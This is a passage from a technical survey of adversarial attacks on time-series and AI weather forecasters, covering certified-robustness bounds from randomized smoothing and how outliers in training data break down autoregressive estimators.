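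Their simulation supports the predicted growth only weakly. They trained small linear models on a noisy sine wave and found that the error under attack rose with both the window and the horizon. When they varied the horizon, the largest eigenvalue of the feedback loop stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, so a change mostly persisted, and the total error rose because there were more forecasts to add up. When they varied the window, the encoder's largest eigenvalue was between 0.87 and 0.93, so the encoder was stable and could not have caused exponential growth.

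Anand and Pappas limit the attack by requiring that it not set off a detector, rather than by capping the size of the changes. In the basic version, the detector compares each incoming reading with the average of the earlier forecasts for that time and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Those forecasts may be based on altered data, so the attacker can shift that average.

A detector may allow changes that any size limit would forbid. For example, an encoder might output $v_t - 1.39\,v_{t-1}$. If the attacker adds a false signal that grows by 39% at every step, the output hardly changes, even though the signal grows more than 700-fold in 20 steps. Control engineers call 1.39 an unstable zero, and Anand and Pappas found one of that size in a trained encoder. A detector that examined only the encoder's output would miss the attack, but a simple check on the raw readings would catch it.

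Three Spacetime models were trained on altered inputs and tested on one customer's hourly electricity use. Without an attack, each had an average absolute error of about 46 kilowatts, compared with 48 for the original model.

| Limit on the attacker | Size of the attack ($L_2$) | Error under attack (kW) | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on an autoencoder | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
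| Detector based on forecast error | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Cap on changes to the input | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual series. Anand and Pappas conclude from the last column that training against this detector gives the most robust model, about 10% better than training with a cap. But the detector also let through the largest attacks, which caused more than twice the error of those that passed the forecast-error detector. It also raised four to five false alarms a month, compared with two to three a year for the forecast-error detector. Anand and Pappas don't report the original model's error under attack on these data, so the benefit of the training is unclear. On three other datasets, the training cut the error under attack by 3% to 16%.

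Anand and Pappas also describe an attack that needs no access to the model. For an accurate forecaster, it amounts to multiplying the whole lookback window by a constant. If the forecaster scales its output in proportion to its input, the attacker can choose the constant so that the forecast error stays just below the alarm threshold. When the true future values have a Euclidean length of 2,000 and the threshold is 400, the attacker can raise every reading by almost 20%.

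On US births data, the scaling attack raised the error from 379 to 922, while a gradient attack with full access to the model left it at about 380, so the gradient attack was far from the worst case. A practical obstacle to the scaling attack is that the attacker needs the future values, or good estimates of them, to choose the constant.

### Weather models that feed back their own output

Many AI weather models forecast recursively. They take the current state of the atmosphere, predict the state 6 to 24 hours later, and use that prediction as the next input. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that advances 12 hours at a time. GenCast produces each new state by removing noise from a random starting point in 40 steps.

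The model makes a two-day forecast in four recursive steps, each with 40 noise-removal steps, so an exact gradient would have to pass through 160 noise-removal steps. Imgrund and colleagues used only two per forecast step, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, for a total of eight. They redrew the noise levels in each of 50 rounds so that the final changes did not depend on a single draw. When they replaced this approximation with the simpler one used to train GenCast, the attack's effect fell by 41% for wind speed and 66% for rainfall.

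The attacker altered the model's two input states, each with more than five million values. The changes to each variable had to average zero over the globe. Their size depended on the background error, which is the typical gap between a short-range forecast and the state that meteorologists later estimate from observations. The largest attack increased the noise by 0.25% of that error's standard deviation.

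Imgrund and colleagues targeted 100 populous places at random times in 2022. An increase of about 0.08% was enough, on average, to make GenCast forecast extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the 0.25% limit, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres.

The attack could also hide real events. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the attacker changed the inputs two and a half days before the peak, with the aim of making the model forecast little rain over the region. In the altered forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before it reached land. The model generated plausible states between the altered inputs and the false outcome, which would make the attack harder for a meteorologist to spot.

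The changes in the input are also difficult to detect. Even a statistical test based on perfect knowledge of the normal amount of noise would have caught only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

The threat to a real weather service is less certain. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that one satellite could introduce this much noise, but they altered the finished global grid, whereas a real attacker would have to alter raw observations before the weather service combined them with many others. The service also issues new forecasts as data arrive, so the attacker would have to keep altering observations. The attack also requires the model's weights. An attacker without them who learned by trial and error from 1,000 forecasts, at one every 12 hours, would need about 500 days.

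Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, which advances its forecast six hours at a time. Random noise had little effect on its forecasts, but a crafted change to temperature made a 24-hour forecast resemble the conditions predicted for 120 hours ahead. Averaged over the values they altered, the crafted changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise when they covered the whole globe and twice as large when they covered only part of South America. Arif and colleagues describe these changes as smaller than the noise, with 57% and 11% of its total length respectively, but the noise covered all 20 variables over the whole globe, while the crafted changes altered only temperature.

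The regional attack moved the forecast but did not reproduce the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model mixes information between regions at each step, which dilutes a local change. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) reports a similar limit with GraphCast, another recursive model. The attacker first constructs a false forecast that puts a tropical cyclone on a chosen track, then searches for inputs that would produce it. Sometimes no allowed change to the inputs can produce that forecast.

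### When does feedback amplify an attack?

Small errors should grow quickly in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, and *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) argues that this is why recursive weather models amplify their own errors. But how much errors grow depends heavily on the model's time step. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the weather model Pangu-Weather. With 24-hour steps, small changes to the starting state grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. With one-hour steps, the smallest changes grew fastest, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

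Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slow growth to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. The model learns how that motion affects larger weather patterns on average, but not how rapidly errors grow within it. A forecasting model with long time steps may therefore damp disturbances that a physical simulation would amplify.

Their changes were not designed to do damage, which helps explain why GenCast, with its 12-hour steps, could still be so vulnerable. Suppose a forecast depends on ten million input values, and the model amplifies changes in one particular direction 1,000-fold but leaves changes perpendicular to it the same size. A random change has almost no component in the amplified direction, so its length grows by only about 5% on average. An attacker who finds that direction can make a change grow 1,000-fold. Tests with random noise, including the ensembles that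 weather services run to gauge uncertainty, would rarely reveal the weakness.

A defender can look for that direction by differentiating the forecast at the step that matters with respect to the original readings. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix is the factor by which the worst small change is multiplied. If it is below one, the model damps every small change by that step, even if some individual steps amplify them. If it is far above one, an attacker can exploit the feedback, provided the target is reachable and the required readings would pass inspection. The calculation holds only near one forecast, so it can reveal a weakness but cannot rule out a larger change that does more damage.

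## Can test-time certificates be extended to streams and forecasts?

A smoothing certificate guarantees one output against every change to its input that is shorter than the certified radius. It also holds against an attacker who alters each reading once, if the changes inside each window stay within that window's radius. Suppose every 96-hour window of standardized demand has a radius of 0.64. An attacker who changes one reading every 96 hours by 0.6 cannot overturn any certified output, because each window contains exactly one altered reading. Two such changes in the same window have a combined length of 0.85, which exceeds the radius, so the certificate no longer applies.

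Certificates for single windows give much weaker protection when the attacker has a budget for the whole stream. To overturn an output, the attacker must make changes totaling at least $R$ in its window, but each change counts in up to $L$ windows. An attacker who changes readings by an average of $\epsilon$ can therefore overturn at most a fraction $L\epsilon/R$ of the certified outputs. In the hourly example, this bound reaches 100% when $\epsilon$ is 0.0067, which is enough to change one reading in every 96 by 0.64.

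The certificate also depends on when the defender draws the noise. In the original procedure, the defender draws fresh noise for every input, so the attacker must choose a change before the noise exists. A defender on a live stream might instead add noise to each reading once, on arrival, and store the result. An attacker who sees the resulting forecasts can then learn something about the stored noise and choose later changes to exploit it. The original proof does not cover this case, because it compares the clean window with a fixed shift of that window. The proof also does not apply if forecasts affect later readings, for instance because a utility changes its prices in response to them. The attack then changes actual demand, so there is no fixed clean window to compare with.

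### A bound on average performance

Kumar and colleagues bound the average performance over a stream instead of certifying each window. At every time step, a model makes a prediction from the last $w$ items and receives a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the items. The attacker may change some items a lot and others not at all, as long as the average Euclidean length of the changes is at most $\epsilon$.

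The proof starts with one item. If the attacker moves it by a distance $d$, the distribution of its noisy version shifts by the same distance. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. For Gaussian noise it equals

$$\psi(d) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 ,$$

and the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than this. A change of $0.1\sigma$ gives $\psi \approx 0.04$.

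Now replace the clean items in a window with the altered ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the expected score by at most $\psi(d_j)$, where $d_j$ is the change to item $j$, so the window's expected score changes by at most the sum of these terms. When we average over a stream of $t$ steps, each item counts in at most $w$ windows:

$$|\tilde Z - \tilde Z_\epsilon| \;\le\; \frac{w}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \psi(d_j) \;\le\; w\,\psi(\epsilon) .$$

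Here $\tilde Z$ is the average expected score without an attack, and $\tilde Z_\epsilon$ is the lowest average an attacker can cause. The last step relies on $\psi$ being concave, meaning that its curve flattens as $d$ grows, so the average of $\psi(d_j)$ cannot exceed $\psi$ of the average change.

With $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$ and $w = 2$, average performance falls by at most 0.08 regardless of the stream's length, so a model that scores 90% on noisy data keeps at least 82%. At the same $\epsilon$, the bound exceeds one once $w$ reaches 26 and no longer guarantees anything. For a window of 96 readings, the average change has to be below $0.026\sigma$ for the bound to guarantee anything, and below $0.0026\sigma$ to guarantee a loss of less than ten percentage points.

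The same bound holds for an attacker who can rewrite an item differently in each window that contains it, with $\epsilon$ now the average over all the rewritten copies. The theorem therefore gives no better guarantee against an attacker who must make the same change in every window, even though per-window attacks did almost seven times as much damage as the unified attack in Su and colleagues' TimesNet experiment.

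### How loose is the bound?

Kumar and colleagues say they have not proved that their bound is tight. It is loose partly because it ignores how well the model performs without an attack. For $w = 1$, a clean accuracy of 90% and a change of $0.1\sigma$, Cohen and colleagues' formula limits the loss to 1.9 percentage points, while Kumar and colleagues' bound limits it to 4.0. The two limits agree when the clean accuracy is close to 50%.

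Adding up the items one by one loses more. The total variation distance between two noisy windows depends only on the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is at most the sum of the changes to the items. If we replace the whole window at once and then average as before, we get

$$|\tilde Z - \tilde Z_\epsilon| \le \psi(w\epsilon) \le w\,\psi(\epsilon) .$$

At $w = 26$ and $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$, this limits the loss to 0.81, while the published bound gives 1.04. The 0.81 limit can hardly be improved without further assumptions, because an attacker who puts the whole budget into one item out of every 26 moves each window by $2.6\sigma$, which can lower the worst possible model's score from 0.90 to 0.10. Long windows are therefore a real weakness in the worst case, not just a product of the proof.

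Both versions assume that the altered items are fixed before the defender draws the noise. A different argument extends $w\psi(\epsilon)$ to an attacker who reacts to stored noise. In this argument, the clean and attacked streams run side by side, with the noise arranged so that the noisy items agree as often as possible. Whatever the attacker has seen so far, the two versions of the next item differ with probability at most $\psi(d)$. A prediction can differ only if at least one of the $w$ items in its window differs. The argument requires the stream itself to be independent of the predictions.

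### Grouping readings into larger items

An item can hold more than one reading. For a forecaster with a 96-hour lookback window, an item could be one hour, with $w = 96$, or a two-day block, with $w = 2$. The table compares the published bound under both choices for two attacks with the same average change per reading.

| Attack | Hourly items | Two-day items |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading changes by $0.01\sigma$ | 0.38 | 0.06 |
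| One reading in 48 changes by $0.48\sigma$ | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Grouping helps in the first row because small changes to all 48 readings in a block combine to a length of only $0.01\sigma\sqrt{48} \approx 0.07\sigma$. It doesn't help when the attacker concentrates on one reading per block. A smaller $w$ is not an improvement in itself, because the unit of the budget changes with it.

Grouping also affects how often the model predicts. If the window moves by one item at a time, two-day items allow only one forecast every two days. A forecaster that runs every hour can still use two-day items in the proof, but its 96-hour window then usually overlaps three items instead of two, so the bound is about 50% larger.

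### The speech and activity experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested their bound on two classification tasks, mainly with $w = 2$. In the speech task, each item was a quarter-second of audio (4,000 samples) in which the network had to recognize a spoken digit or background noise. In the activity task, each item was five seconds of six motion-sensor signals (250 time steps), which the network had to classify as an activity such as walking or sitting.

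The noise for the activity task had a standard deviation of between 4 and 10, while the signals had a standard deviation of 1. With $\sigma = 4$ and $w = 2$, the certificate limits the loss to eight percentage points when the average item changes by 0.4. A change of 0.4 spread evenly over an item's 1,500 values alters each value by about a hundredth of the signal's standard deviation. An attacker could also put the whole 0.4 into a single value.

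The attack on the stream was greedy. At each step it could alter only the newest item. It looked for the smallest change that would cause an error, and left the item unchanged if that change exceeded the budget. The smoothed models always performed better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, though this gap narrowed when the attacker could rewrite items in every window. Longer windows gave weaker certificates, consistent with the theorem. The defence takes little compute because it needs one noisy copy of the input per prediction, while ordinary smoothing needs many thousands.

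To apply the bound to forecasts, a user could score each forecast 1 if it is within 5 megawatts of actual demand and 0 otherwise. The user could instead cap the error. If errors above 50 megawatts count as 50, then with $w = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$ the average capped error can rise by at most $50 \times 0.08 = 4$ megawatts. The bound cannot limit uncapped squared error, because a few enormous errors could dominate the average. The forecast horizon does not appear in the bound, even for a recursive forecast, provided the defender smooths the whole recursion as one function.

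### When an early change affects everything later

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts to collect rewards, and its actions influence what it observes next. Certificates for such agents must account for this feedback, which the sliding-window bound leaves out. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to each observation before the agent acts. The attacker can choose each change based on everything that has happened so far, with a total $L_2$ budget of $B$ over the episode.

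Suppose that, without an attack, the noisy agent achieves some goal with probability at least $p$. Under any attack within the budget, it still achieves that goal with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

This is the same formula as for a single input, but the single-input proof does not establish it here, because the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution when later changes depend on earlier noise. Kumar, Levine and Feizi first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, and then that, in the worst case, an attacker who reacts to events can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. They also construct an environment and an agent for which the bound is exact.

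The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer if the attacker gets a new budget at each step. A limit of $\epsilon$ per step gives a total budget of $B = \epsilon\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The table shows the guaranteed success rate for an agent that succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes, with $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$.

| Steps in the episode | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 87% |
| 100 | 74% |
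| 400 | 36% |
| 900 | 9% |

If the stream doesn't depend on the predictions and the model uses only the last $w$ items, an early mismatch between the clean and attacked streams stops affecting the predictions after $w$ steps. An agent's first wrong move, however, can put it in a different position for the rest of the episode. A forecaster that remembers the whole past has the same problem even if its forecasts don't influence the stream, since one false reading might affect every later forecast.

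Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, reach a similar result for an attacker with a separate budget at each step. Their percentile bound says that the median total reward under attack is at least as high as the clean percentile

$$p' = \Phi\big(-\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\big),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. With $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$, this is the 16th percentile after 100 steps and the 2nd after 400. Their bound on the mean reward, which also weakens with $\sqrt H$, is looser still. For rewards between 0 and 1 and the same $\epsilon$, it guarantees nothing beyond 157 steps.

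They also describe a method that certifies each action separately instead of smoothing the whole episode at once. It lists the actions that an attacker could cause at each step and searches all the resulting sequences for the lowest total reward. On the road-crossing game Freeway, this bound often matched the reward under an actual attack. On Pong, the method certified rewards above zero only for small attacks. The number of sequences can grow exponentially, and the method requires a deterministic environment and a finite list of actions. It might suit a trading rule that chooses between buying and selling, but not a forecast that can take any value.

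Kumar, Levine and Feizi tested their certificates on Pong, Freeway and two simple control tasks. The attacker could alter each video frame only once, when it first appeared, but the altered frame then stayed in the agent's memory, just as a false meter reading stays in a lookback window. In one-round Pong, which takes about 100 steps, and in balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed performance of smoothed agents was higher than that of undefended agents under a practical attack. The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

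The theorem could apply to a utility whose forecasts influence prices and therefore demand, with a goal such as keeping the month's total cost below a limit. The utility would need to know how often it meets that goal when its inputs are noisy. The game experiments estimated this from 10,000 episodes, but each month happens only once, so the utility would need a realistic simulator of how customers respond. If its forecasts did not affect demand, it could replay its records many times with fresh noise.

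### Certificates for forecast distributions

Yoon and colleagues define two kinds of robustness for forecast distributions and give certificates for both. The first is stability when an attacker adds noise to the lookback window. The second is consistency under a time shift, their term for the arrival of new readings.

Against added noise, the defender perturbs every reading in the lookback window with independent Gaussian noise, runs the forecaster once to draw a possible future, and repeats this many times. The proof turns the forecast into a set of yes-or-no questions. For each threshold $r$, let $G(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most $r$. The ordinary smoothing argument limits how far an attack can move that probability. Adding up the movements over all thresholds gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.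 For small attacks, the distance per unit of attack is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr ,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast has a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$ and the bound is simply $s/\sigma$.

We can check this on the AR(2) model with weights 0.5 and −0.6. An attack with Euclidean norm 1 can move its one-step forecast by at most $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.78$. Suppose the model's forecast distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

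| Noise $\sigma$ | Spread of the smoothed forecast | Certified movement per unit of attack | Actual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

More noise brings the certificate closer to the forecaster's true sensitivity but makes the forecast four times as uncertain. The noise does not make this forecaster more robust, because the forecaster is linear and averaging a linear function over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged. Smoothing can reduce the sensitivity of the mean forecast only if the model is nonlinear.

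Yoon and colleagues get one constant that works for every input by assuming that extreme forecasts are unlikely, with the same limit on their probability for all inputs. The assumption holds if the means and variances of the forecasts are bounded across all inputs. A model that forecasts tomorrow's value as today's value violates it unless the readings are bounded. Even when the assumption holds, the constant can be large. If all forecasts lie between 0 and 100 megawatts and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, the general bound guarantees only that an attack of length 1 megawatt moves the forecast by at most 8 megawatts.

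The guarantee applies to each future step separately, and its constant does not grow with the horizon if the same limit on extreme forecasts holds at every step. This is possible because noise is added only once, to the observed window, before the recursion runs. A recursive model that amplifies changes can still have a weak guarantee, because it also amplifies the smoothing noise, which spreads out the later forecasts and raises $s$.

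### When a new reading arrives

For a time shift, the defender adds noise only to the values after the old readings, whether those values are new observations or the model's own predictions. Until the new reading arrives, the model uses its mean forecast for that step as input for later steps. The reading then replaces the mean forecast, and the smoothing theorem limits the effect on the next forecast according to the difference between the two.

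That next forecast then becomes input as well. The guarantee says that later forecasts change by at most a constant times the surprise in the new reading, but leaves the size of the constant open. If each smoothed step can change by at most $C$ times the length of the change in its inputs, compounding gives a factor of

$$C\,(1 + C^2)^{(h-2)/2}$$

for the forecast at step $h$, counting the new reading as step one. With $C = 0.8$ and $h = 24$, the factor is about 185. As with other one-step bounds, this may greatly overstate what happens in a particular model.

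It is also less clear that a forecaster should have this kind of robustness. A model that ignored every new reading would satisfy the definition, even though forecasts for the next day should change when demand jumps because a heat wave has begun.

Yoon and colleagues tested both defences on DeepAR, a recursive neural forecaster, using exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a mixed collection of daily series. Against the attack of Dang-Nhu and colleagues, smoothing an ordinary model usually reduced the error at moderate and high attack budgets, but sometimes raised it slightly at low ones. Training on noisy data helped more at every budget, and often improved accuracy even without an attack. In some cases, combining the two gave the lowest errors under strong attacks.

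The time-shift test appended one reading at between a tenth and ten times its true value. The undefended models coped well when the reading was nearly right but became inconsistent as the error grew. Training with noise also helped here, and smoothing the future values often helped further when the reading was very wrong. The test measured how much the forecast changed, not whether it became less accurate.

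The first experiment does not quite match the theorem, which assumes that the amount of noise stays fixed. The defender scaled the noise in proportion to each reading, and Yoon and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to a rescaled forecaster. But the defender has only the altered readings to scale by, so an attack changes the amount of noise as well as its centre.

### Point forecasts and shifts in timing

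The median of a model's outputs over noisy copies of its input can be used to certify a single number, even if the outputs are unbounded. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues use this method for anomaly detection, where a model scores each window and raises an alarm if the score is too high. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attack changes the window by at most $r$ in Euclidean norm, the median score after the attack lies between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ percentiles of the scores for noisy copies of the clean window. For $r = \sigma/2$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

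The same calculation works for a point forecast. If the 31st and 69th percentiles of a utility's noisy forecasts are 96 and 105 megawatts, no attack of that size can push the median forecast outside this range. The utility can calculate the range, with a small sampling error, before it knows actual demand.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues then convert the $L_2$ radius $r$ into a limit on dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. They draw an envelope around the original series from the highest and lowest values within a few time steps of each reading. If a reading in the altered series lies outside the envelope, every permitted alignment matches it to an original reading at least as far away as the envelope. These distances to the envelope give a lower bound on the DTW distance, known as the Keogh bound. They then find the smallest value of this bound among all changes with an $L_2$ norm greater than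 $r$. Any series with a DTW distance below that value must lie inside the $L_2$ ball, where the certificate already holds.

The result depends on how much the series varies. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance from reading $i$ to the further edge of the envelope, and let $R$ be the Euclidean length of all these distances together. An attacker can move every reading to its edge without raising the lower bound at all, which uses up a length of $R$. If $r \le R$, the certified DTW radius is therefore zero. Otherwise, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues give it as

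$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M ,$$

where $M$ is the largest $\Delta_i$. This appears to be too generous when more than one $\Delta_i$ is above zero. Take four readings with $\Delta_i = 1$ and an $L_2$ radius of 3, so that $R = 2$, $M = 1$ and $e \approx 1.45$. Moving each reading by 1.5 gives a change of length 3 that goes only 0.5 beyond the envelope at each reading, so the lower bound is 1. In general, the conversion supports a radius of $r - R$. The published radii may still be correct, because the true DTW distance can exceed the lower bound, but the Keogh bound alone does not establish them. The share of inputs with a radius above zero is the same either way.

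That share ranged from 11% to almost 100% in tests of three detectors on eight datasets, with windows of 50 readings. The highest figure is misleading because it came from a detector that detected almost nothing after smoothing. On credit-card data, that detector had a positive radius for 99.9% of inputs, but smoothing had cut its F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003.

In a separate test, an attacker could make changes of up to 1.0 in DTW distance, well above the average certified radius. On spacecraft telemetry, the F1 score was 0.69 without a defence, 0.67 with ordinary smoothing and 0.78 with the new method. A certificate does not alter a model's outputs, so the improvement must come from the new method's smoothing, which uses percentiles and a denoising step.

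The DTW certificate can in principle be applied to forecasts, since the conversion works for any smoothed function with a numerical output, but it would be of little use for a typical demand series. If each hour differs from the edge of its envelope by 0.2 standard deviations, $R$ is about 1.96 for a 96-hour window. With $\sigma = 0.5$, even the smallest positive DTW radius then requires percentiles beyond 0.004% and 99.996%, so the guaranteed range would contain almost every noisy forecast. The certificate would be more useful for series that stay flat for long periods, provided the exact timing of a change should not affect the forecast.

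### Recent extensions and a comparison

Work from 2026 has made certificates for numerical outputs more practical, but mostly for one input at a time. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) centres its guarantee for a single predicted number on the smoothed model's output, which the user knows immediately, rather than on the true value. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing to models that predict where a moving object will go. If the attack is small enough, existing theory gives a bounded set that contains the smoothed prediction with high probability. A predicted path is similar to a multi-step forecast, but neither method deals with an attack budget shared across overlapping windows.

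Anand and Pappas instead analyse the forecaster's structure without adding noise. Using their bounds, they identify the size of the decoder's hidden state as a source of vulnerability, in addition to the unstable dynamics already discussed.

The table compares the main guarantees. "Recursion" means that the model uses its own predictions as inputs within one forecast, and "response" means that predictions affect later observations. Where the table lists recursion for a smoothing method, the defender must smooth the whole recursive forecast as one function.

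| Certificate | Output | Unit of the budget | Effect of window or horizon | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | One classification | $L_2$ change to one input | A fixed limit per reading uses up the radius in proportion to $\sqrt L$ | Recursion |
| Kumar and colleagues, sliding window | Average score from 0 to 1 | Average change per item | Up to $w$ times weaker; stream length has no effect | Recursion |
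| Kumar, Levine and Feizi | Chance of reaching a goal, or total reward | Total $L_2$ change over an episode | None for a fixed total; a fixed limit per step grows with $\sqrt T$ | Recursion and response |
| Wu and colleagues, whole-episode smoothing | Mean or percentile of total reward | $L_2$ change per step | Weakens with $\sqrt H$ | Recursion and response |
| Yoon and colleagues, added noise | Distribution at each future step | $L_2$ change to the lookback window | No direct dependence on $H$ if all steps share the same tail limit | Recursion |
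| Yoon and colleagues, time shift | Distribution at each remaining step | Distance between new readings and earlier forecasts | The constant may grow with the horizon | Recursion |
| Liu, Alpcan and colleagues | Anomaly decision; adaptable to a point forecast | DTW distance for one window | Often zero for long or variable windows | Recursion, if adapted |
| Anand and Pappas | Forecasts from a linear state-space model | $L_2$ change to the lookback window | Can grow exponentially if the model is unstable | Recursion |

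## How much corrupted training data can an estimator withstand when observations are dependent?

The attacks discussed so far alter the inputs to a trained forecaster. An attacker who alters the historical data before training changes the model itself, and therefore every later forecast. Statisticians have studied this kind of corruption for decades, usually under the name of outliers. Their standard measure of how much an estimator can withstand is the breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted data at which its estimates stop being informative. With independent data, the best estimators have a breakdown point of 50%. In a time series it is often much lower, partly because one bad reading corrupts several training examples.

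### One bad reading, several bad rows

Fitting an AR(d) model is a regression with one row per time step. The response is $v_t$ and the inputs are the $d$ values before it. With $d = 2$ and six readings, the rows are:

| Row | Inputs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v_1, v_2$ | $v_3$ |
| 2 | $v_2, v_3$ | $v_4$ |
| 3 | $v_3, v_4$ | $v_5$ |
| 4 | $v_4, v_5$ | $v_6$ |

If $v_3$ is false, three of the four rows are wrong. In general a bad reading enters $d + 1$ rows, once as the response and $d$ times as an input. Let $e_t$ be the amount the attacker adds to reading $t$, and let $w_1, \dots, w_d$ be the true weights. Even a model with exactly these weights then has an extra error in row $t$ of

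$$b_t = e_t - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, e_{t-i} .$$

A forecaster that predicts the next hourly reading from the last 96 trains on rows of 97 readings, and each reading appears in 97 rows. If 1% of the readings are false, at random positions, a row is clean with probability $0.99^{97} \approx 0.38$, so 62% of the rows contain at least one false value. A method that tolerates bad values in up to half of its rows would reach its limit when 0.7% of the readings are false. This count can exaggerate the damage, because a false reading adds almost nothing to a row's error if the true weight on that input is near zero.

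### False readings and real shocks

Additive outliers (false readings) and innovation outliers (shocks that later values inherit) affect training very differently. Suppose each value in a noiseless series is half the previous one, and 38 is added to the third value. The least-squares estimate of an AR(1) model's coefficient is $\sum v_{t-1} v_t / \sum v_{t-1}^2$.

| | Readings | Errors at the true coefficient | Estimate |
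|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Additive outlier | 8, 4, 40, 1, 0.5 | 0, 38, −19, 0 | 0.14 |
| Innovation outlier | 8, 4, 40, 20, 10 | 0, 38, 0, 0 | 0.57 |

With the additive outlier, the row that goes from 40 to 1 makes high values appear to vanish at once, and least squares gives this row a lot of influence because its input is large. With the innovation outlier, the equally influential row goes from 40 to 20, which fits the true model exactly. A larger shock widens the gap between the two estimates. If the third value were 1,000, the estimate would be 0.005 with the additive outlier and 0.503 with the innovation outlier.

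According to *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2016), statisticians have traditionally regarded innovation outliers as helpful and additive outliers as harder to handle. So an attacker who changes actual electricity demand by switching large machines on and off may help a forecasting model learn the true dynamics of demand, but falsifying the meter readings causes it to learn the wrong ones.

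### How least squares loses the coefficient

In a long record, the least-squares estimate for an AR(1) model approaches the covariance of neighbouring values divided by the variance. If the coefficient is $\theta$ and the noise has variance one, these are

$$\gamma(1) = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta^2}, \qquad \gamma(0) = \frac{1}{1-\theta^2} .$$

Suppose an attacker falsifies a share $p$ of the readings at random, adding $\zeta$ to half of them and subtracting it from the other half. Reisen and Fajardo (2011), in *Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties*, show that independent outliers of this kind raise the variance, here by $p\zeta^2$, but leave the covariance between different time steps unchanged. Dividing the old covariance by the new variance gives

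$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta/(1-\theta^2)}{1/(1-\theta^2) + p\zeta^2} = \frac{\theta}{1 + p\,(1-\theta^2)\,\zeta^2} ,$$

the formula that appears in Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

When $\theta = 0.8$ and 5% of the readings are false, the estimate falls to about 0.55 at $\zeta = 5$, which is three standard deviations of this series. It falls to 0.29 at $\zeta = 10$ and to 0.02 at $\zeta = 50$. If demand is 10 megawatts above normal, the true model predicts that it will be 8 megawatts above normal an hour later, while the model with the estimate of 0.55 predicts 5.5.

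The attacker can also push the estimated coefficient up by falsifying readings in runs instead of scattering them. In runs of ten with the same shift, nine out of ten false readings are followed by another, so the covariance rises by $0.9\,p\zeta^2$. If the true coefficient is 0.5, with $p$ = 5% and $\zeta = 5$, scattered outliers lower the estimate to 0.26, while runs of ten raise it to 0.69. *Robust Estimation for ARMA Models* (Muler, Peña and Yohai, 2009) describes a mild form of this effect. When a large share of the readings was bad, some outliers fell next to each other by chance, which raised the correlation and made the bias smaller.

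### When has an estimate broken down?

An estimator is usually said to break down when corrupted data can push its estimate towards infinity. One huge value can do this to the mean, while the median of independent data stays bounded until half of the values are bad. This definition doesn't capture how the least-squares estimate of an AR(1) coefficient fails. A single, sufficiently large additive outlier drives the estimate to zero, which looks like an ordinary result because it is the centre of the range from −1 to 1.

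Genton and Lucas therefore ask whether we can still distinguish clean processes by their estimates. They take all AR(1) processes with coefficients between −1 and 1, add outliers, and look at the resulting set of estimates. The estimator breaks down when this set shrinks to isolated points as the outliers grow. For least squares, the set shrinks to the single point zero at any positive $p$, so the breakdown point is 0%.

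The breakdown point depends on which processes the set includes. If it includes processes with coefficients of exactly 1 and −1, least squares has a breakdown point of 100%. The factor $1 - \theta^2$ in the formula is zero for these processes, and the estimate can still separate them from the rest.

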